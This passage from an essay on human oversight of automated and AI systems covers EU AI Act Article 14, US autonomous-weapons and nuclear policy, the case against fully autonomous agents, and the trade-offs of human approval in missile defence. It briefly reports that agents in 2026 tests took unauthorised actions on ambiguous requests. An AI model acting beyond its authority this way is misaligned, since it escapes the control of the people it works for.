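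Article 14 does not require a person to approve each action. It comes closest for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as images of their faces. Before anyone acts on an identification, at least two competent people must separately confirm it. Lawmakers can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate.

The obligations now apply from 2 December 2027 to standalone high-risk systems, which the Act lists in an annex, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026). An amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, introduced the delay and took effect on 27 July 2026, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026) reports. The delay gives the EU's standards body time to explain how providers can comply.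 An agent that only pays invoices is probably not in the annex, so its owner may never have to follow Article 14.

Nobody has yet settled what "effectively" means in Article 14 of the EU AI Act. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) says it is challenging to define when oversight is effective, or when overseers recognise automation bias, and that testing for compliance is likely to be complex. An overseer may understand automation bias and still approve a bad payment. The measured share of bad actions that overseers catch would be better evidence, but Article 14 sets no minimum.

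The duty to make overseers aware of automation bias falls mainly on the system's suppliers. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that this doesn't adequately address how design and context cause the bias. A supplier can put a warning on the screen but can't stop an employer from giving one clerk 120 payments a day to check. A forum post, *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, favours Green's (2022) proposal to make institutions justify and evaluate their use of a system, subject to democratic approval, instead of relying on individual overseers.

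### Weapons and nuclear decisions

US policy permits autonomous weapons, though it is often mistaken for a ban. The January 2023 version of Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force," but it doesn't require a person to approve every shot. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use. The directive exempts from this review some operator-supervised systems that defend ships and bases against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle.

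The directive also requires a weapon to stop or get an operator's input before continuing if it can't complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended. The department's staff must follow the directive, but the department can waive the senior review when there is an urgent military need, and it can rewrite the policy without a vote in Congress.

Commitments on nuclear weapons are worded more firmly but are no more legally binding. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or end nuclear use. The word "informing" matters for input integrity because it extends the promise to the warning data that reaches the president. Britain and France made a similar commitment that year.

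In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons." Their statement covers only the decision, so an automated warning system that misled the person deciding would not violate it. None of these commitments is a treaty or includes a way for other countries to check compliance.

The decision rule supports withholding autonomy here even if p is extremely small, because no plausible time saving could justify the loss. But requiring a human decision is not enough by itself. In 1980, officers rejected false warnings of an attack because they could compare them with the sensors, but a president without reliable data would be a weak safeguard.

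### The dispute over full autonomy

Margaret Mitchell and three colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face would go further and rule out fully autonomous agents, which can write and run new code beyond limits their developers have set. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), they rank agents by how much control people give up to them and argue that the risks to people increase at each level. They cite the false missile warnings of 1980 as a precedent for keeping people in control.

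The paper's case rests on an analysis of the values at stake, such as safety, privacy and trust, not on measured losses. It is strongest where nobody can put a limit on L. A designer can calculate the most that an agent with one payment tool and a daily limit could lose, but can't do this for an agent that can build its own tools. The invoice agent would not be fully autonomous in this sense, even if it made payments without asking anyone. A company could therefore accept the paper's conclusion and still automate small payments to long-standing accounts.

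Another reason to limit autonomy is that agents can take unauthorised actions even without an attacker, and gates on inputs don't address this. In 2026, agents did so without any corrupted inputs, for example in Ji and colleagues' tests with ambiguous requests.

The argument against withholding autonomy is that a slow or inattentive person can make outcomes worse. In missile defence, for example, if a ship's radar first detects a low-flying missile 20 km away, and the missile travels at 700 metres per second, the crew has about 29 seconds to identify it, decide and fire. Requiring human approval in that time may mean the ship doesn't fire at all.

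Requiring human approval before a weapon fires saves lives only if enough alarms are false. In an illustrative case, a missile that gets through kills 30 sailors, and firing at a false target destroys an aircraft with 200 people on board. Automatic fire stops 80% of missiles. Waiting for approval reduces this to 50%, but the reviewer prevents 70% of mistaken shots. On average, waiting leads to nine more deaths per real missile and 140 fewer per false target. Automatic fire therefore saves more lives only if more than about 94% of alarms are real. That might be true during a mass attack, but not on a quiet day in a busy shipping lane.

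Accidents provide evidence both for and against withholding autonomy. In July 1988, the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's system correctly recorded the airliner climbing, but crew members told the captain that it was descending towards them. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. The system had classified the Tornado as a missile. A review by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later found that Patriot operated largely automatically and that its operators had been trained to trust the software. The operators could have stopped a mistaken shot, but they had little time or reason to question what the screen showed.

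Some automatic actions need no human approval because a false alarm does little damage. The US Air Force's F-16s have a system that pulls the aircraft up when it is about to hit the ground, and it has saved several pilots who had passed out or become disoriented. An unconscious pilot can't approve the manoeuvre, and an unnecessary pull-up usually wastes only a few seconds of flight. Missile defence also leaves little time for approval, but a false alarm can do far more damage. A commander can't study each target in 29 seconds, but can decide beforehand where and when the system may fire automatically, and switch that mode off when airliners are nearby.
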